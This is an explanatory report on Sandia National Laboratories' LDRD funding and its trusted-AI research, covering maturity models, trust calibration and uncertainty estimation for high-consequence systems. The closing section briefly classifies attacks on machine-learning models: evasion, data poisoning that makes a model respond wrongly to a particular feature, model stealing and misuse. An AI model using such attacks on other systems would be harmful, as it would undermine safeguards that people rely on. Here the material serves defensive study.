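# Sandia National Laboratories' LDRD research on trustworthy AI for high-consequence systems

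## What is LDRD, and how did Sandia build an AI program with it?

Sandia National Laboratories is a United States government laboratory whose main work is engineering nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and a subsidiary of Honeywell International runs it under contract. Its main sites are in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. In *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia*, Feddema (2020), a Sandia research manager, lists the laboratory's share of the weapon as radar, safety systems, gas transfer systems, neutron generators, and arming, fuzing and firing systems, plus integrating the whole warhead. Sandia does not design the nuclear explosive. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), a watchdog group, puts nuclear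 weapons at 62.7 percent of Sandia's budget request for fiscal 2027, about $3.5 billion. Another 28.7 percent is work for customers outside DOE, such as the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Most of Sandia's funding comes from sponsors who pay for specific work, such as a component or a simulation. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) money, by contrast, goes to research projects that a DOE laboratory chooses itself. Sandia spends part of it on research into what it calls trusted AI, meaning artificial intelligence that people could rely on where an error would be grave, as in weapons, nuclear monitoring or the power grid.

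### Where the money comes from

The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, let its laboratories spend some funds on their own ideas, partly to keep good scientists from leaving. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), DOE made this a formal program in 1985 and renamed it LDRD in 1991. Its legal basis is Public Law 101-510, the defense authorization act for fiscal 1991, and DOE Order 413.2C contains the working rules.

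The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to give each of the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore) between 5 and 7 percent of the DOE money that laboratory receives for national security work, to use for LDRD. Each laboratory's director picks the projects, and their legal purpose is to maintain "the vitality of the laboratory in defense-related scientific disciplines." A separate section, the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025), sets a general cap of 6 percent for DOE's contractor-run laboratories and no minimum. Congress set the ceiling at 8 percent in the appropriations act for fiscal 2006 and at 6 percent in the one for 2014, then gave the weapons laboratories their present range in the defense act for fiscal 2016. It re-enacted both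 provisions in December 2025.

A laboratory funds LDRD through overhead rather than a separate appropriation. It adds a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work and spends the pooled money on projects it selects. An Air Force office that pays Sandia for a study therefore also pays a little toward LDRD. Proposals to outside agencies must state the charge, and money from the Department of Homeland Security may go only to LDRD work that supports that department's missions. DOE reviews every project and must concur before work begins.

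In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, Sandia spent $260.6 million on 536 LDRD projects, about 5.1 percent of its costs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The median project received $445,000. The Department of Energy (DOE) reports slightly more, $265.4 million and 5.48 percent, because Sandia leaves out the cost of managing the program and DOE divides by a smaller total that excludes LDRD and large construction projects. By DOE's count, Sandia spent the most on LDRD of the 17 national laboratories, about a quarter of the $1.01 billion total. The year before, Sandia had 572 projects with a median of $406,000, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2024 Annual Report* (2025), so the program has recently shifted toward fewer, larger grants.

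### How Sandia divides it

Sandia gives the program three objectives. "Mission agility" covers work that could soon help with a new security problem. "Technical vitality" covers longer-range science that may yield a capability years later. "Workforce development" covers recruiting and training, which are a large part of what LDRD does. The program supported 278 postdoctoral researchers in fiscal 2025, and 19 of them moved into staff jobs.

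Sandia divides the LDRD budget into investment areas, each with a research theme set by the laboratory's leaders. Seven areas, the Research Foundations, follow scientific disciplines such as computing and materials. Others, the Mission Foundations, follow Sandia's five national security portfolios and fund more applied work. The chief research officer and the laboratory's leadership oversee a third group, the Strategic Initiatives, which includes the two forms of funding most relevant to trustworthy AI.

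A Grand Challenge is a single large project in which a team from several disciplines works on one major research obstacle. The 2025 Grand Challenges included work on radiation-hardened computing. A mission campaign is its own investment area, which funds many separate projects over several years to carry research from concept to use in a mission. Each campaign also runs its own competition. Sandia National Laboratories' *Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign FY26 Call* (2024) invited proposals for one such campaign ten months before the fiscal year began. The 2025 annual report features four campaigns, on digital assurance, resilient space systems, pulsed power and advanced manufacturing. None of them is about AI, though AI appears within them.

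### Measuring what it buys

It is hard to establish whether this research produces worthwhile results, and the measures in use come mostly from the laboratories. LDRD also gets some outside scrutiny. In May 2016 the director of DOE's Office of Science asked the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, which advises the department, to review LDRD across the national laboratories. DOE also reports to Congress every year, but mainly to account for spending. In the report, DOE certifies that spending stayed within the legal limits and relies on each laboratory's own review of whether its projects were relevant to the customers who paid for them.

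Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore measure the results of LDRD with a common set of indicators that their own working group drew up. The central idea is "LDRD roots," which an achievement has if an LDRD project was essential to it, even many years earlier. Of the R&D 100 Awards (an industry prize for new technology) that Sandia won over the past twenty years, 70 percent have LDRD roots. Of the staff whom Sandia has promoted to senior scientist or engineer since fiscal 2011, 76 percent had worked on LDRD.

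These numbers are respectable, but there is nothing to compare them with. Good scientists tend to win LDRD money, so one would expect Sandia's most honored people to have received it, and nobody knows what they would have done with other funding. Sandia also points out that LDRD accounts for a far larger share of its papers and patents than of its costs. This is to be expected when much of the remaining budget pays for engineering and production, which yield fewer papers.

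Sandia National Laboratories concedes part of this. It says numerical measures of research success are generally difficult to create, and the working group produced them only for technical vitality and workforce development. The evidence for mission agility consists of project highlights, or "success stories." Mission Support and Test Services, the contractor that runs a similar program at the Nevada nuclear security site, divides its evidence in much the same way, with numbers for the short term and stories for the long term. This matters for trusted AI in particular because whether an AI tool led to a better decision about a weapon or a satellite is a mission question, and the laboratories answer mission questions with examples they select themselves.

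### Why Sandia wants AI research of its own

Companies spend far more on AI than Sandia's whole LDRD budget, so the laboratory needs a reason not to simply buy what they make. Feddema (2021) gave a reason in *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, presented at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop. He argued that Sandia's high-consequence decisions require high confidence, and that they often involve conditions in which commercial machine learning performs poorly.

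Sparse data is the most basic of these. Sandia wants to detect counterfeit and aging parts in nuclear weapons, but it has few examples to learn from, many sources of variation between parts, and no good physical model to make up for the missing data. Detecting nuclear proliferation requires a model to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data, where nobody can supply the right answer for it to learn from. Time is short in cyber and intelligence operations, where analysts face many high-consequence transactions a minute in a constantly changing stream of data. Across Sandia's missions, the time available ranges from milliseconds to days, according to Feddema's earlier briefing. Size, weight and power are also limited, most obviously on satellites. One LDRD project in the 2024 annual report used analog computing to detect objects from space. Analog circuits can process data where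 a sensor collects it, using little energy.

The last condition is the presence of an adversary. In automatic target recognition, the adversary disguises its equipment and may hold back its most distinctive capabilities and tactics until a war starts. The training data is then deliberately misleading, and the model first has to recognize the real equipment and tactics during the war, when its accuracy matters most.

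A weapons laboratory is unusual in facing several of these conditions at once while aiming for very high reliability. Few of the conditions are unique to it, since banks also face adversaries and phone makers also work within tight power limits. Feddema's 2020 briefing gives "Five 9's" as Sandia's typical design target, which means 99.999 percent reliability, or at most one failure in 100,000 tries. To demonstrate that by testing alone, at 95 percent confidence, an engineer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure (roughly three divided by the failure rate). There aren't enough aged weapon parts for that many trials, so engineers need other kinds of evidence. Feddema argued for doing the work at Sandia because the laboratory already had long experience producing such evidence.

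Three terms from that experience recur in this subject. Verification and validation means checking that a model is built and solved correctly, and that it represents the real world well enough for its use. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and why, for example because of noisy measurements, mislabeled examples or a poor choice of model. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs or training data that causes the model to make mistakes. Sandia developed the first two largely for simulations of physical systems, and they do not automatically transfer to neural networks. An engineer can check a simulation of heat flow against known equations, but there are no such equations for a neural network trained to spot odd-looking components.

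### The Trusted AI Strategic Initiative

Sandia responded with a five-year research program on trusted AI, which Feddema announced in the 2020 briefing. It initially had five topics: the mathematics of machine learning, uncertainty quantification, ways to build physics and expert knowledge into models, learning from scarce or poor data, and defense against tampering. By November 2021, Sandia had regrouped the work into three thrusts.

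Mathematical foundations covers what can be proved about a method, such as the best performance anyone could expect on a class of problems, or what a model can safely infer from limited data. Efficient and secure systems covers hardware, running methods at large scale, and attackers who change tactics abruptly. Usability and trust concerns the people who use the output. Its questions include whether to automate a task and whether a measurable property of a system could predict how far users will trust it. Sandia distinguishes a user's trust from a system's trustworthiness. The roadmap for all three ran from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025.

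The initiative coordinates projects and is not one of the funding forms described above. Feddema called it an "LDRD research campaign," but he also listed AI projects with other sponsors in fiscal 2021, nine under the computing research program of DOE's Office of Science and seven under NNSA's simulation program. An AI paper from Sandia is therefore not necessarily LDRD work.

Feddema's counts of AI projects within LDRD are the best available. In fiscal 2020, 80 LDRD projects, roughly 20 percent, had a significant focus on AI. In fiscal 2021 the count was 126, or 28 percent, but it also included projects that made significant use of AI while studying something else. An unknown part of the increase therefore comes from the broader definition.

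There is no later count of AI projects. The performance indicators in the 2024 and 2025 annual reports tally projects, patents and papers without separating out AI. A new count would face the same problem of defining AI projects. The 2025 report highlights one project under "Artificial Intelligence," which uses generative AI to draw insights from qualitative data. But it puts a project that uses machine learning to discover materials under advanced materials, and one that uses neural networks to find quantum computing errors under quantum technology. Sandia describes its LDRD investment in AI as "substantial and growing" but does not give a sum.

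The roadmap's last year is over, and the initiative's formal status is unclear. Trusted AI remains a stated aim, and the 2025 report calls trusted AI tools "a differentiating thrust" of Sandia's AI research.

### Leadership and priorities in 2026

Sandia's AI leadership has changed, and its emphasis has shifted toward adopting AI faster. In April, Sandia Lab News (2026) described Tina Nenoff, who holds the laboratory's highest technical rank, as leading its AI strategy. The newspaper was covering a two-day summit on AI for nuclear deterrence that drew more than 600 people, where one director told staff who might hesitate to use AI in their work that "not taking a risk is a risk." Sandia then had about nine AI projects for nuclear security, all funded by NNSA; the newspaper does not mention LDRD in connection with them. Sandia National Laboratories has since named Rob Leland its first chief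 AI officer and asked him to bring in AI "rapidly and responsibly." Leland previously oversaw LDRD as the laboratory's vice president for science and technology, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Robert Leland*.

Sandia now divides its attention between its own AI programs and large outside ones. In July, Horwath (2026) reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects under the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion DOE effort to speed up science with AI. Sandia leads six of them and is a partner on 17 others. AI also remains on the list of LDRD research needs that Sandia National Laboratories (2025) sent to university faculty for fiscal 2027, though only as one keyword among many.

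A new legal restriction may also affect the choice of projects. Since December 2025, the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025) has limited NNSA's funding for AI research to nuclear security missions. Agencies outside DOE can still pay the laboratories the full cost of AI work that does not interfere with those missions. The provision does not mention LDRD, which is funded by overhead on work for NNSA and other sponsors. Applying the rule to that overhead would hardly affect weapons research, but it could make LDRD projects on AI for biosecurity and large physics experiments, both among the needs Feddema listed in 2021, harder to justify.

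## How does Sandia judge how far an AI system should be trusted?

In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, Sandia researchers Stracuzzi and Speed (2020) write, "Trust is not the goal." They want people to use a tool appropriately and make better decisions with it, and trust can rise without either. They reject the view, often held by developers of AI tools for national security, that analysts ignore a tool because they distrust it and that greater accuracy or clearer explanations would win them over. An analyst may trust a tool more than it deserves, or trust it the right amount but apply it to the wrong question. Even appropriate use can have bad effects, and an analyst who says she distrusts a tool may still let it sway her.

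Sandia researchers have since adapted a grading scheme from physics simulation to machine learning, written a new one for AI, and proposed a way to certify AI systems that act in the physical world.

### What a decision reveals about trust

Stracuzzi and Speed define trust as a measurement of the user. A researcher can ask users how far they trust a tool, or compare their decisions with its recommendations, and the two measures often disagree. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and describes how far people should rely on it, in general or for one prediction. Engineers have proposed many signs of trustworthiness, including accuracy, uncertainty estimates, transparency and a humanlike manner. As of 2020, researchers had not firmly established how most of these affect users' trust. One reason, according to a 2020 Sandia report also by Stracuzzi and Speed, is that computer scientists,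 statisticians and psychologists all study the question but rarely cite one another, so they have no agreed theory of what influences trust.

Matching trust to trustworthiness, or trust calibration, is hard to measure even in a simple case. Stracuzzi and Speed use a coronavirus test, which resembles a detection algorithm because it gives a yes or no and hides complicated error rates. They give no figures, so the following are illustrative. Suppose that 5 percent of patients are infected, that the test detects 90 percent of infections (its sensitivity), and that it correctly clears 95 percent of healthy people (its specificity). Of 10,000 patients, 500 are infected and 450 of those test positive. Another 475 positives come from the 9,500 healthy patients. The chance that a patient with a positive result is infected is therefore

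450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 49 percent.

Now suppose a doctor puts the chance at 89 percent. That is the correct answer if she judged the chance of infection to be 30 percent before the test, perhaps because the patient has a fever and an infected spouse. If her answer is too high, she may have trusted the test far too much. She may also have weighed the test properly but given too much weight to a cough, considered something irrelevant, or weighed everything correctly and then made a mistake in her reasoning. All of these errors can lead to the same diagnosis, but only some concern trust in the test.

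To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know what the doctor already believed and how she weighed each piece of information. The researcher would also need the true probabilities for comparison, and these are often unknown or change over time, as when a new variant of the virus makes a test less sensitive. A doctor can usually find out later whether the patient was infected, but a national security analyst looking for a hidden weapons program may never learn whether it existed.

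Stracuzzi and Speed recommend measuring several things together: whether the tool answers the right question, how well it performs, what users say about it, whether they rely on it when it is reliable, and whether their decisions improve. Workload, time limits and the user's ability to do the task alone can change the results. Even well-calibrated trust carries risks. People grow complacent with very reliable systems, especially when busy, and become worse at noticing errors or taking over. They also tend to punish a machine more severely than a person for the same mistake.

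### From credibility to trust

In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) adds the idea of credibility, the technical evidence behind a model. This evidence includes verification, validation, uncertainty quantification and data quality. In Acquesta's scheme, credibility supports trustworthiness, which requires that developers know and account for a model's biases and that someone can interpret or explain its output. A decision maker may then come to trust a trustworthy model. Acquesta defines trust as the state of a decision maker who uses the model's predictions.

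Acquesta warns that people may trust a model even if nobody has established its credibility. For example, engineers could come to trust a model that inspects weapon parts because it has given correct answers for a year, even if nobody has checked whether its training data covered parts from a new supplier.

Sandia's public pages do not define "trusted AI" or "secure AI". *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* lists "trusted AI" among the laboratory's areas of work, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has the same sentence with "secure AI" instead. Neither page explains the difference. The Sandia Lab News article *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) uses both phrases.

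### Adapting a scale from physics simulation

Sandia already had a way to grade the credibility of simulations, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano designed it for programs that solve the partial differential equations describing an engineered system (*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, 2007). *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, describes it as a tool for eliciting expert judgment, used at Sandia mainly for nuclear weapons.

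Assessors grade six elements of a simulation project from 0 to 3. Level 0 means little or no assessment and heavy reliance on personal judgment. Level 3 means formal assessment, with independent outside reviewers covering essentially all of it. The required level depends on the stakes. Acquesta says level 0 suits an early scoping study, while level 3 suits a certification decision based on the simulation.

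The scale rates the work behind a prediction, not whether the prediction is accurate enough for the job. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining the six scores, because a high score can hide a low one. They found that managers want a summary anyway, so they recommend always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together.

Acquesta adapts the six elements to machine learning as follows.

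| Element for simulations | Element for machine learning | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Assessors examine the training data instead of the detail of the geometry |
| Physics and material models | Domain awareness | The knowledge to preserve may come from any field, not only physics |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | There are usually no governing equations to check against |
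| Validation | Validation | Carries over readily |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Carries over readily |
| No direct equivalent | Explainability | Assessors must also grade the methods that produce explanations |

According to Sandia News, developers of a machine learning model must first show that the data is credible, because the model depends primarily on it. A simulation instead takes its structure from physics or other expert knowledge, and engineers use data to adjust some of its parameters or to check its predictions.

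Even the elements that carry over need care because their meaning can change. In machine learning, "validation" often means testing a model on examples held back from the same dataset. Engineers validate a simulation against physical experiments, and they ask how closely those experiments resemble the intended use. A model that does well on the held-back examples can still fail the engineering test if the whole dataset differs from conditions in the field.

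Verification is harder still, and Acquesta calls it one of the hardest elements to define. An engineer can test a simulation on a problem with a known exact solution by making the computational grid finer and checking that the error shrinks as theory predicts. This test isn't possible for a neural network without governing equations. A partial substitute is the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and training may not find it, because the process can get stuck at settings that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

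Acquesta illustrates the difficulty with epidemic models. A standard model uses differential equations to track how people move between groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Those equations leave out influences such as quarantine, so researchers can add a neural network that learns the missing part from case data. The hybrid keeps the experts' equations and may fit reality better, but it adds uncertainty from the network's parameters, its architecture and the numerical methods used to train it. The assessor has to combine this with the uncertainty already in the equations, and Acquesta leaves open how the network affects the total uncertainty.

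An explanation of a model's output can be inaccurate, even though many developers hope that explanations will make people trust the model. *A framework for evaluating the maturity level of machine learning explanations* (2024), a Sandia talk, therefore proposed maturity requirements for explanations used in high-consequence decisions, modeled on those for simulations.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

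The simulation scale is for specialists assessing a model. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) aimed for a framework that developers could explain to nonexperts within an hour-long meeting. The team, mostly from Sandia, surveyed a dozen existing accounts of trust and grouped their overlapping factors into five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

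An expert familiar with the system grades each dimension from 1 to 4 for a particular task. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension; at level 2, developers have taken basic steps; at level 3, they have analyzed it systematically; and at level 4, the analysis is comprehensive and covers the human and the AI working together. For performance, level 2 requires a known result on at least one task similar to the intended one. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the intended task, with at least one relevant estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well people do their own jobs with the system, which is close to the decision quality that Stracuzzi and Speed asked for.

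A system reaches a level only by meeting all the criteria for it. If it meets some criteria for a higher level, the assessor can note them, but the score stays the same.

Steinmetz and colleagues graded two systems themselves.

| Dimension | GPT-4-Turbo, answering nuclear science questions | PhaseNet ensemble, timing seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
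| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

In the GPT-4-Turbo example, a hypothetical analyst checks reports of site visits against nuclear nonproliferation agreements. She uses ChatGPT without web access to ask the model about the nuclear science involved. The model had results on general benchmarks, including 32nd place on a set of science questions called ScienceQA, but none specific to nuclear science. It also gave the analyst no measure of uncertainty. For these reasons, it got a 2 for performance. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest testing it on NuclearQA, a set of 100 relevant questions. The model also got a 2 for bias, because researchers had studied its bias only for other uses.

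GPT-4-Turbo got a 1 for transparency because users could not inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It could offer explanations after the fact, but these may not reflect how it reached an answer. It got a 2 for safety and security. OpenAI's testing with simulated attacks met part of level 3, but the analyst's questions went to an outside company and the training data was private. Its only 3 was for its convenient interface.

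PhaseNet is a neural network that finds when the primary and secondary waves of a seismic event reach a sensor, which helps an analyst tell an earthquake from a mining explosion. The graded version combines several such networks trained on data from Italy. It scored 3 for performance because researchers had tested it on the intended task and used the differences between the networks to estimate uncertainty. It scored 2 for transparency because users could examine the weights and experiment with the system, which gave them a rough understanding of it. It had no safeguards against misuse, nobody had considered its security, and using it required programming in Python.

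The scale grades what people know about a system and what they have done to make it safe and usable, so a low score does not mean that the tool is bad. Seismologists widely use PhaseNet models because they perform well, despite the three 1s. Even a 3 for performance means that the evidence is good, not that accuracy is high. The GPT-4-Turbo example remains useful although OpenAI has long since replaced the model, because a far more capable successor with private weights would still get a 1 for transparency.

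The all-criteria rule stops developers from using one strength to offset a gap, but it discards information. Researchers had identified sources of bias in PhaseNet and measured bias in its data. Nobody had measured robustness, meaning how well performance holds up when conditions change, so the dimension combining bias and robustness got a 1. An earlier poster, *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), had seven dimensions and graded the two separately. Five dimensions are easier to explain in a meeting, but they make some systems look as if nobody had studied them.

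Steinmetz and colleagues admit that some of their criteria are subjective because they wrote their model to fit many kinds of AI. To give GPT-4-Turbo a 2 for performance, for instance, an assessor must decide that general science questions are similar enough to nuclear ones. The paper does not test whether independent assessors would agree on the scores, or whether seeing the scores would help people calibrate their trust. They report that their model has been very useful in conversations between developers and users. That is a reasonable use, since the model gives both sides a list of things to ask about, but its usefulness in conversation is weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

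### From grading to certification

A grade does not determine whether to deploy a system. Steinmetz and colleagues say the required levels depend on the users and the task, and the simulation scale does not show whether a system meets its requirements. Certification requires a yes-or-no decision, and Acquesta's slides list progress toward a certification process for trusted AI as a five-year goal for Sandia. In *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), Darling, Milewicz and colleagues, including Acquesta and Speed, call existing credibility checks necessary but insufficient for certification. They consider the checks incomplete and too hard for people outside machine learning to interpret.

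*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2025), released in January 2026, proposes a way to certify AI with a physical presence, such as drones and autonomous vehicles. It starts with the characteristics of trustworthy AI listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as safety and privacy. Assessors would grade each one at every stage of a system's life, from writing requirements to monitoring it in use.

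Darling and colleagues sketch five levels for robustness. At level 1, developers test a few scenarios and make informal claims. Level 2 requires documented scenarios that cover the expected operating conditions, and level 3 requires systematic testing with numerical limits on performance. Level 4 adds formal statistical guarantees, such as a method that gives a range of answers containing the right one at a specified rate. Level 5 requires mathematical proof that the parts of a system combine to give the whole the desired properties. Darling and colleagues offer these levels only as an example and have not written the detailed criteria an assessor would need.

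The distinctive part of the proposal is a "measurement mechanism", which must produce a number with clear thresholds. Crossing a threshold must trigger some action, such as calling for human review. Where possible, the mechanism should also come with mathematical guarantees. The main example is uncertainty quantification. A requirement might state that a detector's uncertainty must stay below 0.3 in specified weather, and the detector could switch to a more cautious mode whenever its uncertainty exceeded that limit. Document reviews, by contrast, cannot detect that a sensor has deteriorated after certification.

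Darling and colleagues are trying this out on a system that detects drones in images. Real images covering every aircraft, landscape and type of weather would be expensive to collect, so the team generates synthetic ones. It measures uncertainty mainly by comparing the predictions of several models. It then finds the images with the highest uncertainty, generates more like them, retrains the models and measures uncertainty again.

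In preliminary results, the model is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high. This is encouraging, because a threshold would be useless without such a link, but the paper doesn't report how strong the correlation is. The method can also miss errors that all the models share. If they all confidently mistake a disguised drone for a bird, the measured uncertainty will be low, and the team will not know to generate more images of that kind. Success on synthetic images would need to be confirmed on real ones.

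Much of what a certifier would need is still missing. The team has not determined which features, such as lighting or the size of the aircraft, cause the uncertainty. It also has not found a way to turn a finding like high uncertainty over forests at dusk into a maturity score, or to decide how much testing is enough. A more sensitive detector misses fewer drones but raises more false alarms, which lead operators to ignore it. Darling and colleagues propose using optimization to make such trade-offs explicit. Someone would still have to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional drone detected, and the answer may differ between an airport and a battlefield.

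### Who paid for the frameworks

The frameworks fit the usability and trust thrust of Sandia's trusted AI initiative, but there is no good evidence that LDRD funded any of them. The catalog record for Stracuzzi and Speed's report lists NNSA as the sponsor but names no program. Oberkampf and colleagues published the simulation scale under Sandia's operating contract with DOE, which does not show where the funding came from either.

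Acquesta's slides also don't name a funding program. A different sponsor, NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program, funded a related project, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021). That project used the simulation scale as a guide for assessing machine learning predictions about nuclear weapons when experimental data is scarce.

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model paper names no LDRD grant. Steinmetz's 2024 poster has the heading "Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D," the name of an NNSA research program. Its catalog entry, Sandia National Laboratories' *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (2024), lists the sponsor as "Other (NNSA)." Nonproliferation money is therefore the most likely source of funding for the early work, and it would fit the nuclear and seismic examples. The certification paper names only Sandia's operating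 contract, so its funding program is unknown.

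## What has the research shown about uncertainty, tampering and users' trust?

Sandia's grading schemes give an AI system credit for estimating its own uncertainty, and the certification proposal would make a drone detector more cautious when its uncertainty passes a limit. Both are useful only if the estimates are good. An LDRD project that reported in 2023 worked on how to check such estimates.

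### Checking stated confidence

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it usually attaches a probability to each answer. Its confidence is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence and 75 are correct, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

Expected calibration error extends this to all of a model's predictions. The tester groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

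expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the same model also makes 100 predictions at 60 percent confidence and gets 58 right, the second gap is 0.02 and the overall error is 0.085.

A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If 70 percent of parts are sound, a model that gives every part a 70 percent chance of being sound has an error of zero but cannot help an inspector find a bad one. Mistakes can also cancel within a bin, as when a model is overconfident about parts from a new supplier and underconfident about parts from familiar ones.

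Ries, Michalenko and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, used two measures from traditional statistics, coverage and width. These apply to methods that give a range for a probability, such as 80 to 90 percent, instead of a single figure. Coverage is how often the ranges contain the true probability, which should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval. Width matters because a range from 0 to 100 percent always contains the true probability but is useless to the user.

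Measuring coverage is difficult because nobody knows the true probabilities for real data. An inspector can cut open a part and learn that it was faulty, but not that its chance of being faulty was 12 percent. The team therefore simulated data so that it could set the probabilities itself. Adams, Baiyasi and colleagues found in the LDRD project's final report, *Improving and Assessing the Quality of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, that the quality of uncertainty estimates can differ greatly between models trained on the same data. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method is sound just because it produces such estimates.

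No method for estimating uncertainty has emerged as the best. In a comparison on two simulated datasets, Bayesian neural networks (which learn a range of plausible settings rather than one) did better when fitted by extensive random sampling than when fitted by a quicker approximation. Groups of networks trained on resampled data did better than groups that differed only in their random starting points. These results are for fairly simple problems. The Adams team also developed ways to simulate images and other realistic data for such tests.

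A smaller LDRD project by Adams, Berman and colleagues studied conformal prediction, a method that guarantees how often a model's list of candidate answers will include the right one. The developer runs a finished model on examples held back from training and works out how many candidates the model must list to include the right answer, say, 90 percent of the time. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-back examples. This is a weak assumption in much of statistics but a strong one for Sandia, which wants to recognize equipment that an adversary has altered. The 90 percent is also an average over all cases, so the method can do much worse on a rare and important kind.

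### Distance from the training data

Doak and Darling point out in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* that most methods of estimating uncertainty learn from the same data as the model, so they can have the same gaps. A network trained only on trucks and tanks may classify a bridge-laying vehicle as a tank with high confidence. Sandia catalogs the paper as an ordinary technical report, not an LDRD report, so its funding is unclear.

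An alternative is to ignore the model's confidence and measure how close the new case is to the training examples. *Geometric Measures of Trustworthiness for Machine Learning Predictions*, a 2024 report by Smith, Datta and colleagues on their LDRD project, explores this approach. It distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Model uncertainty comes from the choice of model and from estimating its settings, data uncertainty from noise and overlapping categories, and distributional uncertainty from a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model is used on. The geometric measures address data and distributional uncertainty.

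The idea has a precursor outside Sandia. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, a 2018 conference paper, introduced a "trust score" that measures how closely a classifier agrees with a simpler method based on the nearest training examples. If the classifier labels an object a tank but the nearest examples are trucks, the score is low. In many situations, the score predicted errors better than the classifier's own confidence did.

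Distance from the training data can flag the bridge-laying vehicle, and the nearest known examples can show the user why it was flagged. But a case close to the training data can still be hard if it lies where two categories overlap, so Smith and colleagues' measures have to consider which examples are nearby as well as how near they are. If those examples are mislabeled, they will also mislead the user.

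A deeper difficulty is defining "close." Two photographs of the same truck at noon and at dusk differ in almost every pixel, while a small disguise may change very few. Developers can measure distance in the features that a network has learned, but if its training never required it to detect the detail that separates a real vehicle from a decoy, it may place both at the same point. Attackers can also exploit this by making a tiny change that leaves an image very close to the original but produces a confident wrong answer. Conversely, a prediction for a distant case may be safe if a simple physical law still holds there.

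### Borrowing knowledge when data is scarce

When few examples resemble the cases of interest, a developer can try transfer learning, which uses data from a related problem. But a model that learned from the wrong source may perform worse than one trained only on the scarce data.

*Trust-Enhancing Probabilistic Transfer Learning for Sparse and Noisy Data Environments* (Bridgman, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports on an LDRD project about how to decide when transferring knowledge from one model to another is worthwhile and how much to transfer. Feddema's 2021 description of the project's aims also included choosing which model to transfer from. The framework treats all three decisions as questions about uncertainty, using Bayesian methods that update an estimate as evidence arrives.

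A made-up example shows what "how much" can mean. Suppose a simulation puts the strength of a joint at 10 units, with a standard error of 1, and a few tests on real joints average 14, with a standard error of 2. Statisticians normally weight each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives

(10 × 1 + 14 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 10.8

If the engineer doubts the simulation and gives it a tenth of its normal weight, the answer becomes 12.9. If she ignores the simulation, the answer is 14. In this example, the choice of weight affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

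Scarce data also make it hard to determine the weight. The two estimates differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance or could mean that the simulation is wrong about real joints. More tests would resolve the question, but with enough tests there would be less need for the simulation. A probabilistic framework can at least include that uncertainty in the final answer. Sandia's summaries of the geometric and transfer learning projects describe the methods but don't report how much they reduced errors, so the case for either method rests mainly on the reasoning behind it.

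### Detecting tampering

Sandia has also used LDRD to study data that someone has deliberately corrupted. Kegelmeyer (2014) described a project on "counter-adversarial data analysis" that began in April 2013, before the Trusted AI Strategic Initiative existed, with $1.25 million for a year and a half. Its aim was to find general, measurable principles of defense and then turn them into practical methods.

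Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, sort attacks into four kinds. An evasion attack alters an input to cause a wrong output. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to make it respond wrongly to a particular feature. A stealing attack uses repeated queries to copy the model or learn about its training data. Misuse means using a working model for a malicious purpose, such as making fake videos. Smith and colleagues judge that proposed defenses have had limited success.

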